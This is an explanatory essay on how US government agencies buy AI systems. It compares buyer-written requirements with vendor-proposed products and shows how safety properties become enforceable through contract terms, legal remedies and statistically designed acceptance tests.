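# Requirements-Pull and Capability-Push Procurement: Which Makes AI Safety Properties Enforceable

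## What are requirements-pull and capability-push buying?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by government bodies, and it now includes artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In 2025 the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, began posting replacement text for agencies to adopt before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), reported that virtually all federal agencies had adopted that text by September 2026. By then the Council had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings that will make the text permanent, with no date for the final rules.

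Under the definitions in Part 2 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an acquisition starts once an agency has established its needs. The agency then describes what it requires and publishes a solicitation, which is a request for offers. Vendors answer with bids or proposals, and an offer binds the vendor if the agency accepts it. At award, the agency picks a vendor and signs the contract. When the vendor delivers, the agency inspects the product against the contract, often with an agreed acceptance test that the product must pass before the agency has to accept it and pay. During operation, staff use the product and officials administer the contract, sometimes for years.

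A hypothetical benefits agency pays housing and disability support, and it receives more claims than its caseworkers can read. It wants an AI system that sorts incoming claims into queues and flags the ones that look fraudulent. Someone has to describe that system in writing before the agency pays for it, and requirements-pull and capability-push buying differ mainly in who writes the description.

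### Who writes the description of the product

In requirements-pull buying, the buyer states what the product must do and vendors compete to meet those requirements. The benefits agency would begin by asking its caseworkers what goes wrong and looking at what the market sells. Its staff would then write requirements for the queues, speed, error rates and records that the system must keep. Under Part 11 of the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies should, where practicable, let potential bidders comment on requirements and suggest alternatives at this stage, but the agency writes the final text. The agency puts that text in the solicitation, and vendors bid on it. The contract incorporates it at award, and the agency tests the delivered product against it. If the agency wants something different once the system is running, it has to change the contract.

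In capability-push buying, by contrast, vendors propose products they have or plan to build, and the buyer decides whether to take them. A good example is the *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), the standing call through which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) looks for commercial technology that the armed forces could use. DIU does write the first document, which it calls an area of interest, but it keeps the text broader than an ordinary solicitation to leave room for solutions its staff had not thought of. DIU's 2026 call *Hydra* opens with the problem that Space Force operators coordinate by hand because each mission system has its own command and control.

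From there the vendor does most of the writing. It sends the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) a solution brief describing its technology and business, for which DIU recommends no more than five pages or fifteen slides. DIU judges each brief on its merit in addressing the problem and does not rank it against the others. DIU tells vendors on its website to expect a reply within 30 days if it wants to hear more. The company then gives a pitch, with a rough price and schedule and a list of any restrictions on the government's use of its intellectual property. If DIU is still interested, it invites a full proposal, which must include a statement of work listing the tasks and deliverables. In a requirements-pull purchase, the buyer would normally have drafted most of that statement. The company may also propose its own licence terms as a basis for negotiation, though the government cannot accept some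 terms. At award, the negotiated version of the vendor's text becomes the agreement, and the buyer judges the delivered product by whatever measures of success the two sides put in it.

A vendor can start even earlier than this. US rules recognise the unsolicited proposal, in which a company brings an agency a new idea without a government request.

People who favour capability-push tend to say that the two approaches differ in where they start. According to the Strategic Institute's *Guide to OTs* (2021), the traditional system begins only after someone has set the requirements in a separate process, while the flexible agreements that the guide promotes start with an analysis of the problem. *The Reckoning*, a 2026 commentary on defence buying, argues that a detailed specification produces compliance with a document. It says the Pentagon would do better to state a need such as "Provide persistent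 ISR coverage across a distributed maritime theater" (ISR is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) and let industry propose solutions. One reader replied by asking who generates those phrases. The question is fair, because even a one-line need is a choice about what matters, and somebody in government has to be competent to make it.

According to the same commentary, traditional defence contractors spend roughly 3 to 5 percent of revenue on research and recover most of that spending from the government, while venture-backed newcomers spend 10 to 20 percent, out of private capital. A buyer who waits for a finished product therefore avoids the cost of developing it, but arrives after the vendor has made most of the design decisions, including those that affect safety.

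### Specifications and objectives

A requirements document can contain design specifications, performance specifications or both, and the choice determines how much freedom the vendor has. A design specification sets out how the vendor must build the product. For example, the benefits agency might write: "The system shall use a decision-tree model, trained on the agency's claims from the last five years, with the 40 input fields in Annex B." A performance specification sets out the result the product must achieve and leaves the design to the vendor: "The system shall wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100 honest claims."

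The law treats design and performance specifications differently. The Federal Circuit (2025), the appeals court for most US government contract disputes, restated that a key factor in telling them apart is how much discretion the contractor has in carrying out the work. The government gives an implied warranty when it dictates a design, but not when it specifies only performance. Under this warranty, known as the Spearin warranty after an old Supreme Court case, a contractor can recover the costs that result from a breach. A benefits agency that insists on the decision tree therefore takes on some responsibility for whether it works.

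The Defense Standardization Program's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* defines a performance specification as one that states the required results and the criteria for verifying compliance, and defines the environment in which the item must operate. Buyers can easily forget the parts beyond the required results. A requirement of "no more than 1 in 100" is incomplete until the agency specifies which claims it covers, who counts the errors, and how to establish that a claim was honest.

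Under Part 11 of the *FAR Overhaul*, federal agencies should, as far as practicable, state requirements as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics, and should not dictate detailed design solutions prematurely. They may also label some performance levels as targets instead of minimums. This choice affects what an agency can enforce, because a vendor that misses a target has not necessarily broken a promise.

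A statement of objectives is looser still. It gives only the government's overall performance objectives, and the government uses it when it wants to leave each vendor the most room to propose an innovative approach. The benefits agency might write only that it wants "faster decisions on honest claims and earlier detection of fraud." A performance work statement, by contrast, has to describe the required results in specific, objective terms with measurable outcomes. A statement of objectives is still a buyer's document inside an ordinary solicitation, but it leaves so much of the description to the vendor that it sits about halfway between requirements-pull and capability-push buying.

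### The main US contract routes

The legal route an agency picks steers it towards one way of buying or the other. It also affects whose terms the parties start from and what the agency can do if the product fails.

The negotiated contract under FAR Part 15 is the route best suited to requirements-pull. The agency issues a request for proposals and then negotiates over the proposals it receives. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that Part 15 gives agencies the most room to negotiate tailored terms on matters such as data rights and transparency. This route is also slow and process-heavy, and agencies often avoid it for AI.

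Most federal AI purchases go instead through FAR Part 12, the simplified rules for commercial products. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must buy a commercial product when it determines that one is available to meet its needs, a preference that recent US policy has emphasized more. For purchases up to $9 million, the agency can ask for quotations and then send a purchase order. It accepts the vendor's customary public licence for software, to the extent that the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs, and it lets the vendor use its own quality checks before delivery as far as practicable. "Commercial" includes products that will reach the market in time for delivery and products with minor modifications for government use, so a lightly adapted language model could qualify.

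Part 12 is still formally requirements-pull, since the agency states a need and vendors answer it, but in practice it leans heavily towards capability-push. Agencies have to define their requirements in ways that encourage vendors to offer commercial products and, in appropriate cases, modify a requirement so that a commercial product can meet it. As Tillipman notes, the vendor's standard terms are the default starting point, and these include its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product. The tendency towards capability-push is stronger when an agency switches on an AI feature in office software it already licenses, because getting new terms for the feature would mean reopening the whole deal. Much the same happens when an agency orders from the catalogue contracts of the General Services Administration, the government's central buying office, because it inherits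 whatever terms that office negotiated.

Other transaction agreements sit outside the FAR, and their terms are largely whatever the parties negotiate. The Defense Department used them in 2025 for awards worth up to $200 million each to the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Prototype Other Transactions*, from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, gives the conditions for the defence version. The project has to be a prototype, a term broad enough to include a pilot of commercial technology. The agency can go on to full production without a new competition if it chose the vendor competitively, the original agreement provided for production, and the prototype succeeds. The prototype succeeds if it meets the project's key technical goals, satisfies the success metrics in the agreement, or produces "a particularly favorable or unexpected result"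 that justifies production. Under the last option, an official could approve production on the strength of a different result even if the project missed a safety requirement that the agreement had made a success metric.

Agencies tend to use these agreements for capability-push buying more from habit than because of the law, and nothing prevents them from writing in strict requirements. A benefits agency cannot use the defence authority. It would need its own authority from Congress or, more likely, would get a similar result by buying a commercial product.

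Open calls for proposals are the most explicitly capability-push route. A broad agency announcement invites research ideas. The FAR's *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025) allows an agency to use one only where it can expect proposals that take varying approaches. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide to contract types, rules it out for buying a specific system or production quantities, so such an announcement could fund a study of fraud detection but not the agency's working system. A commercial solutions opening is a general solicitation for innovative commercial products or services, according to *212.7000 Scope of subpart* in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. DIU's version has the same name but rests on separate legal authority and results in an other transaction agreement.

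Most purchases mix the two approaches. An agency that writes strict requirements has usually done market research first, so its "needs" already reflect what vendors sell. DIU can attach extra technical criteria to a call, and these are in effect requirements. A contractor building a system to a detailed government specification has to use commercial components where practicable, and a component can come with its own licence. It makes more sense to ask who wrote each line of a contract, and when, than to classify whole contracts as one type or the other.

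### Three kinds of safety property

A safety property is a feature of a system that limits harm. Reliability is how often a system does its task without a specified kind of failure, under stated conditions. For the benefits agency, the obvious measure is the share of honest claims that the system flags as fraud.

An oversight property is a feature that lets people see, approve, stop or reverse what a system does. For example, the agency might want a rule that a caseworker must read the reason for a flag and agree with it before any payment stops. Oversight is separate from reliability, because a system that is right 99 times in 100 may still give staff no way to catch the one error. If a person checks everything a system does, even frequent errors may be tolerable.

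A behavioural constraint is a limit on what a system may do or produce, whoever asks. For example, the agency's system might have to refuse to treat a claimant's ethnicity as grounds for suspicion, even when a manager instructs it to. The agency may demand such a limit, and a vendor may have built its own into the product before the agency saw it.

### The benefits agency's first document

All three properties look different on the first page the agency publishes, which is part of a requirements document under requirements-pull and a short problem statement under capability-push. The wording and figures below are invented, but the right-hand column follows the pattern of DIU's calls.

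| | Requirements-pull | Capability-push |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The system shall place each new claim in one of six queues within an hour and flag suspected fraud, with reasons." | "Honest claimants wait nine weeks for a decision, and we find most fraud after we have paid. We want to see products that could help." |
| Reliability | "The system shall wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100 honest claims, in a test on 10,000 past claims that the agency selects." | "Tell us how accurate your product is and how you know." |
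| Oversight | "No payment shall stop until a caseworker has read the reasons and approved. Staff shall be able to reverse any flag." | "Describe how our caseworkers would work with your product." |
| Behavioural constraint | "The system shall not use ethnicity, or a close substitute for it, as a ground for a flag, whatever a user instructs." | "List any limits built into your product and any restrictions on how we may use it." |
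| What vendors send back | A bid that answers each line | A brief about the product, then a pitch, then a draft statement of work |

The requirements document relies on the agency knowing what to ask for. If 1 in 100 is the wrong figure, or if delay harms claimants more than false flags do, vendors will compete to meet the wrong standard. The problem statement avoids that mistake and may bring in a safeguard that nobody at the agency had imagined, but it contains no safety promise from any vendor. The agency can still ask for one when it negotiates the statement of work and walk away if the vendor refuses, just as DIU reserves the right to cancel a request for a proposal at any point before award. By then, though, the agency is asking for changes to an existing product, and the vendor knows the agency likes it.

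## What makes a safety property enforceable?

The benefits agency can enforce a safety property when five conditions hold: the contract includes the property, the parties have a way to measure it, the agency can check the measurement itself, the property's wording takes precedence over any conflicting vendor terms, and a breach gives the agency a remedy it is able and willing to use. If an early condition fails, the later ones help little, since nobody can test for a promise that the contract leaves out.

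### The five conditions

Suppose a vendor says in its pitch that its system wrongly flags only 1 in 200 honest claims. Unless the contract includes that figure, the agency probably can't enforce it, because courts generally refuse to add earlier promises to a written contract that the parties meant to be complete. The problem is worst in capability-push buying, where vendors make their boldest claims in early briefs and pitches. An agency can address it by attaching the vendor's proposal to the contract, or by putting the figure in the statement of work as a requirement rather than a target.

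The property also needs a measure that an outsider could apply. Every caseworker may agree that the system's reasons for its flags are useless, but a judge will want something firmer than their opinion. "Reasons shall name the fields in the claim that raised the score" is a better requirement than "Reasons shall be clear", because two people who disagree about the system can look at the same flag and settle whether it complies. If the measure is an error rate, a poor system can pass a small test by luck.

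Someone also has to check whether the supplier meets the requirement. LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics services to the US Navy, scored itself a perfect 110 against a federal cybersecurity standard. Government auditors checked in 2024 and gave it a negative score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The company had a written requirement and a numerical measure, but the Navy did not know how well it complied until the audit.

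To check an AI system, an agency needs access to the version staff use, logs of what it did, and test cases the vendor has not seen. Agencies often lack the rights they need for this. Tillipman argued in Washington Technology that commercial buying routes make it hard for the government to secure audit rights and transparency terms. Agencies also need people who can run the tests. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, points out that the strategy made "model objectivity" a main buying criterion without giving contracting officers a method for evaluating compliance. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs were shrinking the workforce that would have to do this evaluation.

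A vendor's licence terms can make a safety requirement unenforceable. Commercial AI products come with licences that may let the vendor change the model at any time, disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap its liability. If those terms conflict with the agency's error limit, the contract's order of precedence determines which prevails. Before the overhaul, the FAR's standard terms for commercial purchases, clause 52.212-4, included such a ranking. The schedule of what the agency was buying came first, attached software licences came fourth of nine, and the specification came last. If an agency put its error limit in the specification and attached the vendor's licence unedited, the licence could therefore have overridden the limit. An agency can prevent this by adding one sentence to the contract stating that the safety requirements prevail over the licence.

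The last condition depends on the agency's situation as much as on the contract's text. An agency that has the right to end the contract but no other way to process claims will find it hard to threaten to leave. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report of such dependence in the military, where commanders had come to rely so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that the government would use its powers to keep the model if the company tried to withdraw it.

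### One property from delivery to damages

The benefits agency's error limit was 1 wrong flag per 100 honest claims, tested on 10,000 past claims that the agency selects. Suppose 9,500 of those claims are honest, so the system is allowed to wrongly flag at most 95 of them. The agency tests the system after the vendor delivers it, and it wrongly flags 190.

Under the usual federal terms, the agency may reject a product that does not conform to the contract, so it rejects the system and withholds payment. It can also require the vendor to fix the system at its own expense. The vendor might raise the score at which the system flags a claim. That could bring the wrong flags down to 90, but it would also let through some fraud that the first version caught. The agency therefore has to rerun every test, including the ones the vendor passed the first time.

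If the repair fails, the agency can accept the system at a lower price or end the contract. A discount is tempting when a deadline is close, but the agency would be giving up the safety property for money, and honest claimants would face the extra flags.

Ending the contract takes longer. For a failure other than late delivery, the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and administer the contract, normally has to send a cure notice first, which traditionally gives the vendor at least ten days to fix the problem. If the vendor does not fix it, the agency can terminate for cause, buy a similar system elsewhere and charge the first vendor for the difference in price. If the first contract was worth $4 million and a comparable replacement costs $5.2 million, the first vendor owes $1.2 million.

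The agency also takes a risk by terminating the contract. If a judge later decides that the test included types of claim the contract did not cover, the standard clauses would convert the termination into one for the government's convenience, and the agency would have to pay the vendor for the work already done. Such disputes can take years. Indiana and IBM litigated for roughly a decade over a failed welfare contract.

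Damages are the weakest remedy for a safety property because they generally compensate the buyer, who is often not the one harmed. When the system wrongly stops a payment, the agency can prove the cost of a caseworker's time, but the claimant falls behind on rent. Standard commercial terms have also excluded liability for consequential damages from defects in accepted products, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. One way around this is to agree on a sum in advance, say $400 for each wrong flag above the limit. Courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable forecast of the loss and not a punishment.

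In traditional supply contracts, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. An AI system can pass its test in March and get worse in September, after the vendor replaces the underlying model. Unless the contract makes the error limit a continuing duty and lets the agency repeat the test after each update, the agency would have to argue that the defect was already hidden in the product it accepted in March.

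### Why unwritten properties get traded away

All of that assumes the agency wrote the property down. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models what happens to properties the agency did not write down. The paper is about when a government should run a service itself or contract it out, with prisons as the main case, but the contractor's side of the model applies to any purchase.

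In the model, a contractor can put effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort saves an amount *c(e)* and also lowers quality by *b(e)*, as when a private prison hires cheaper guards. Both sides can see the drop in quality, but neither could prove it to an outsider, and the contract is vague enough that the cut does not breach it. Each unit of effort costs the contractor 1. The contractor keeps the savings and pays for the effort, so it goes on cutting until one more unit of effort saves exactly what it costs:

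c′(e) = 1

Society also bears the loss of quality, so the best level of effort satisfies a different condition:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor cuts too far because b′(e) is positive. It can do so honestly, since it meets every term it agreed to.

Suppose the agency's contract requires the system to give "reasons" for each flag but does not require the reasons to be accurate. The vendor discovers that it can replace a costly analysis of each claim with stock sentences. Let e be the vendor's effort, c(e) = 20√e the saving, and b(e) = e the lost quality, all in thousands of dollars. The vendor chooses e so that c′(e) = 10/√e = 1, which gives e = 100. The socially optimal effort satisfies c′(e) − b′(e) = 10/√e − 1 = 1, which gives e = 25. The table adds two more cases, and its last column is the saving minus the lost quality and the effort.

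| | Effort | Cost saved | Quality lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Property unwritten | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Property written, vendor expects to pay for half the loss | 44 | 133 | 44 | 44 |
| Vendor needs the agency's approval for the change | 11 | 67 | 11 | 44 |

If the property is unwritten, the vendor gains 100 and the agency and its claimants lose 100, so the net gain is zero. An agency with imperfect remedies should find the third row encouraging. There the vendor expects to pay half the loss, either because damages cover only half of it or because the agency catches and proves a full breach half the time. In both cases, the vendor stops much sooner and most of the possible gain remains. Other curves would give different figures, but some expected liability always moves the vendor closer to the optimum.

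The last row uses the public-ownership case of the model. When the government owns the prison, the manager needs its permission to cut costs, so the two bargain over the saving minus the value of the lost quality. Splitting that amount evenly gives the manager too little reason to cut costs, but it protects quality. A vendor is in a similar position if its contract forbids changes to the AI model without the agency's approval.

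Hart and colleagues found that contractors also invest too little in improvements. A vendor that invents a better safeguard has to negotiate with the buyer to be paid for it. If they split the gain evenly, the vendor stops investing once another dollar would produce less than $2 of benefit, although any benefit above $1 would justify the investment.

Even without a detailed contract, a contractor has the right incentives if suppliers compete and customers can judge quality for themselves, because it loses money on every drop in quality and earns money on every improvement. This is probably the best economic argument for capability-push buying, since a company with thousands of customers can spread the cost of a safeguard over all of them. But the argument applies only to qualities that customers notice. An insurer and a bank using the same product will complain if it is slow, but they are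 unlikely to find out how often it misjudges disability claims.

### Why agencies do not write everything down

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain why buyers don't write every requirement into a contract in full detail, which would be the obvious way to make safety properties enforceable. Their model draws on private building construction, where the buyer has to pay for a comprehensive design before work starts and something unexpected may still come up. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to control costs, but any change requires a new negotiation. A cost-plus contract, in which the buyer reimburses costs and adds a fee, makes changes easier but gives the builder less reason to save. They conclude that cost-plus contracts suit more complex projects.

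*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) examined highway repair contracts, which road agencies award to the lowest bidder and then frequently change. It estimated that the costs of renegotiation significantly affected the bids. A buyer who fails to anticipate changes may therefore pay more at the start, through higher bids, as well as later, when the contract is renegotiated.

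AI systems change faster than roads do. If the benefits agency prescribes a decision tree with 40 input fields and the legislature then creates a new type of benefit, the agency has to reopen the contract to add a forty-first field. A detailed safety requirement can also block a safer product, for instance if a new model would give better explanations in a format the contract doesn't allow. Detailed requirements about results stay usable for longer. A limit of "no more than 1 in 100" still applies after the vendor replaces the model, and so does a duty to repeat the test after every update.

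Contract terms are even harder to change in commercial purchases. In a traditional negotiated contract, the agency can order changes within the contract's general scope and pay for them afterwards. Under the FAR's standard commercial terms, both sides have had to agree to a change in writing, and the price is usually fixed. An agency that leaves a safety property out of a commercial AI purchase therefore needs the vendor's consent to add it later.

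### Who carries the risk of a bad specification

Detailed requirements have another drawback: a buyer that dictates a design gives the Spearin warranty, an implied promise that the design is adequate. The warranty comes from the Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The government's plans required him to move a six-foot sewer and specified its new location, dimensions and materials. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the sewer. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation, because a dam not shown on any plans had diverted water from a neighbouring sewer.

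Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. The government insisted that Spearin was responsible for it, he refused to continue, and after fifteen months of investigation and letters the Navy annulled the contract. The Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 for Spearin, which included $60,000 in lost profit. The government had prescribed the sewer and so had implicitly warranted that it would be adequate. General clauses requiring the contractor to examine the site and check the plans did not shift the risk back to him.

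A benefits agency that prescribes the decision tree could add a clause making the vendor "responsible for the accuracy of the system", but such a general clause would probably not protect the agency. If it also demands an error rate of 1 in 100, the vendor will argue that the tree made that rate impossible. The agency would do better to dictate design only where it cares about the design itself, as is often the case with oversight properties. An agency that requires a caseworker's approval before any payment is stopped wants that step to exist, and it has to accept the risk that busy caseworkers will approve everything.

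When the vendor designs the product, sales law puts some of the risk on the vendor. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a merchant implicitly promises that its goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows of a particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment to choose a suitable product, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. The more a buyer specifies, the harder it is to show such reliance. However, sellers can disclaim these warranties, as software vendors routinely do in their licences, and it is often unclear whether software delivered over the internet counts as goods.

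Federal buyers have had somewhat better protection. In the FAR's standard commercial terms, the vendor warrants that its product is merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. A capability-push buyer should therefore put its problem statement in the contract, because the warranty may not cover a purpose that appears only in the original call for solutions. The precedence problem also applies here, since an attached licence that disclaimed all warranties would have ranked above this warranty.

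### What injured people can recover

Claimants who lose their benefits are not parties to the contract, but they may want to sue the vendor themselves. Whether they can sue depends partly on who chose the design. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Supreme Court majority held that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if it can show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

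The Supreme Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the officials who made them. The manufacturer is therefore not protected from liability for a feature that no official chose. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer is not protected. Nor is the manufacturer of an air conditioner protected when the contract specifies only its cooling capacity and state law requires an extra safety feature.

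This gives capability-push buying an advantage that its supporters rarely mention. A vendor that sells its standard product remains liable to the people it injures, while a vendor that builds to a precise government specification may not be. The difference is not complete, because the majority declined to limit the defence to contractors who had little part in the design, so a vendor could draft a specification, get officials to approve it and then claim protection. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that such approval was "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp".

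The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* in April 2026. A soldier sued Fluor, a military contractor, after one of its Afghan workers carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield. The base's rules required Fluor to escort the man outside his work site and keep him in constant view. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him poorly, that he had built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job, and that he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. The Court allowed the suit to go ahead by six votes to three, reading *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the very thing that the plaintiff complains of.

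A written oversight duty can therefore help injured people as well as the buyer, because a vendor that ignores it cannot claim to have been following orders. The three dissenters thought the suit would draw courts into judging military decisions in a war zone. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could still legislate to block such claims. It is less certain how far any of this applies to a civilian benefits system. The *Boyle* majority wrote about military equipment, although Brennan feared that its rule would cover anything custom-made for the government.

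### False claims of compliance

A vendor that breaks a promise and asks for payment anyway may be liable under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim to the federal government can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the agency that bought the product.

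Cases are difficult when the vendor never lied outright. In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic that billed the public insurer for services by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be fraudulent. A company risks liability if it makes specific representations about what it provided but omits that it broke an important requirement, making those representations misleading. An invoice for "fraud detection with caseworker approval" might be fraudulent in this way if the vendor had switched off the approval step without telling the buyer.

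The requirement must be material, and many cases fail on this point. *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* (Mann, 2016) explains that the breach must be serious enough that the government would have refused to pay, not just that it could have. The Court counted the government's full payment of a claim, made while knowing about the violation, as "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. The legal blog Notice & Comment predicted that courts would cite this passage endlessly, and the law firm Bradley's *A Decade Later, Escobar Is Still Shaping FCA Cases* (2026) describes lower courts still working out parts of the decision.

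If an agency keeps paying for a system it knows is over the error limit, because it needs the system and wants to avoid a dispute, it weakens any fraud case it might bring later. A court will consider whether a requirement was labeled "a condition of payment", but it will also look at what the agency did when the vendor violated it.

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for AI safety, since it also involves technical promises that buyers find hard to check. The law firm Hogan Lovells counted seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act in 2025, most of which began with whistleblower suits. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 (Justice Department, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*). Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). In November, the aerospace contractor ILC Dover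 settled for $13 million, without admitting liability, according to its parent company (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

Settlements do not establish what a court would have decided. But according to Hogan Lovells, the Justice Department's position is that a contractor can be liable for a false statement about compliance alone, even if no hacker got in. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a vendor that certified an error rate it had never tested could be liable before the system harmed any claimant. An honest vendor whose system unexpectedly missed the rate would only have breached its contract.

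This favours buyers who get specific statements in writing. A vendor that promised only to "support fair decisions" has said almost nothing that anyone could prove false. Even the pitch slide may matter, though it never became a contract term, because a knowing lie that wins a contract can support a fraud claim.

### Where disputes go

Most disagreements involve no fraud, and how they are resolved depends on the type of contract. The Contract Disputes Act covers ordinary federal contracts, including commercial ones. The contracting officer first issues a written decision on a claim by either side. A contractor that disagrees can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. As Tillipman explains, the contractor typically has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money.

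This arrangement suits a buyer that wants to enforce a safety property, because the agency's own official makes the first decision and the vendor has to challenge it. It works much less well for a vendor that wants to stop the government from using its model in a forbidden way, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The vendor may get a ruling only months or years after the use.

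Other transaction agreements don't include these enforcement mechanisms by default. Tillipman cites the Defense Department's guide, which states that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them. The parties may include the Act's procedures in their agreement but need not, and they have rights to terminate or claim a remedy only to the extent they negotiated them.

| | Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | Other transaction agreement |
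|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a faulty product | Standard inspection clause | Standard commercial terms | As negotiated |
| Changing a requirement | Agency can order it, within scope, and pays | Both sides must agree | As negotiated |
| Ending the contract for failure | Termination for default | Termination for cause | As negotiated |
| Disputes | Contract Disputes Act | Contract Disputes Act | As negotiated |

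A careful buyer can use the freedom in the last column to negotiate better terms than the standard ones. For example, it could make each payment depend on passing a safety test, so that it never has to sue to get its money back. But a hurried buyer could negotiate an error limit and forget to specify what happens if the vendor exceeds it. It would then have to rely on general contract law, and perhaps argue first about which court should hear the case.

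Many AI models also reach the government inside another company's product. Tillipman notes that the developer's duties may then be set out in a separate commercial agreement with the integrator, the company that assembles the final system. The agency can hold the integrator to the error limit, but the integrator may have no power to change the model. To bind the developer, the agency needs a flow-down clause, which obliges the main contractor to impose the same requirement on its subcontractors, and the developer must be willing to sign it.

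## How can safety properties of AI be written as tests?

The benefits agency allowed at most 95 wrong flags on 9,500 honest claims, or 1 in 100. Because the test is only a sample, a system whose true error rate is right at that limit would pass about half the time, and one with 1.1 wrong flags per 100 would still pass nearly one time in five. To give a system at the limit no more than a 5 percent chance of passing, the agency has to lower the pass mark to 78 wrong flags.

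The lower mark does little harm to a good vendor, because a system with half the permitted error rate would almost never fail it. Rarer failures are much harder to test for.

### A test that allows no failures

Suppose a family facing eviction applies for housing support, the system files the claim as routine, and nobody reads it for nine weeks. The agency decides that fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent claims may end up in the wrong queue, and it writes:

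> The system shall place fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent claims in a non-urgent queue. Before acceptance, the agency shall run the system on 2,995 urgent claims that the vendor has not seen. The system passes if it places all of them in the urgent queue.

The number 2,995 comes from a short derivation. Let *p* be the system's true failure rate. If each claim is an independent trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants that chance to be at most 5 percent for a system that is only just bad enough to break the limit:

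(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is 2,994.2, so the agency needs 2,995 clean trials. When p is small, the number of trials is close to 3/p, which gives about 300 for a limit of 1 in 100 and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

Statisticians say such a test gives 95 percent confidence, meaning that a system at or above the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. People often misread this as a 95 percent chance that a system that passed is good enough, but that chance also depends on how many bad systems vendors submit.

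A system can be better than required and still fail this test. One that is twice as good, with one failure per 2,000 urgent claims, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A system ten times as good as required passes about 74 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of passing, a vendor would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. A vendor that understands this will raise its price or decide not to bid, and the agency may lose the best system by chance.

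The agency can make the test fairer by allowing some failures, but it then needs more trials to keep its own risk at 5 percent.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed (about) | Chance that a system twice as good passes | Chance that a system ten times as good passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

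A small agency may not have received 17,000 urgent claims in its history. It might reasonably choose a moderately sized test that permits only one or two failures. This protects a very good vendor, but the agency has to accept that a system only twice as good as the limit will probably fail.

The contract should also cap the number of retests. A system at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Each attempt should use fresh claims, since a vendor that has seen its failures could fix the system for only those claims. Clean trials from before a repair don't count, because the repair changes the program being tested.

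### What breaks the calculation

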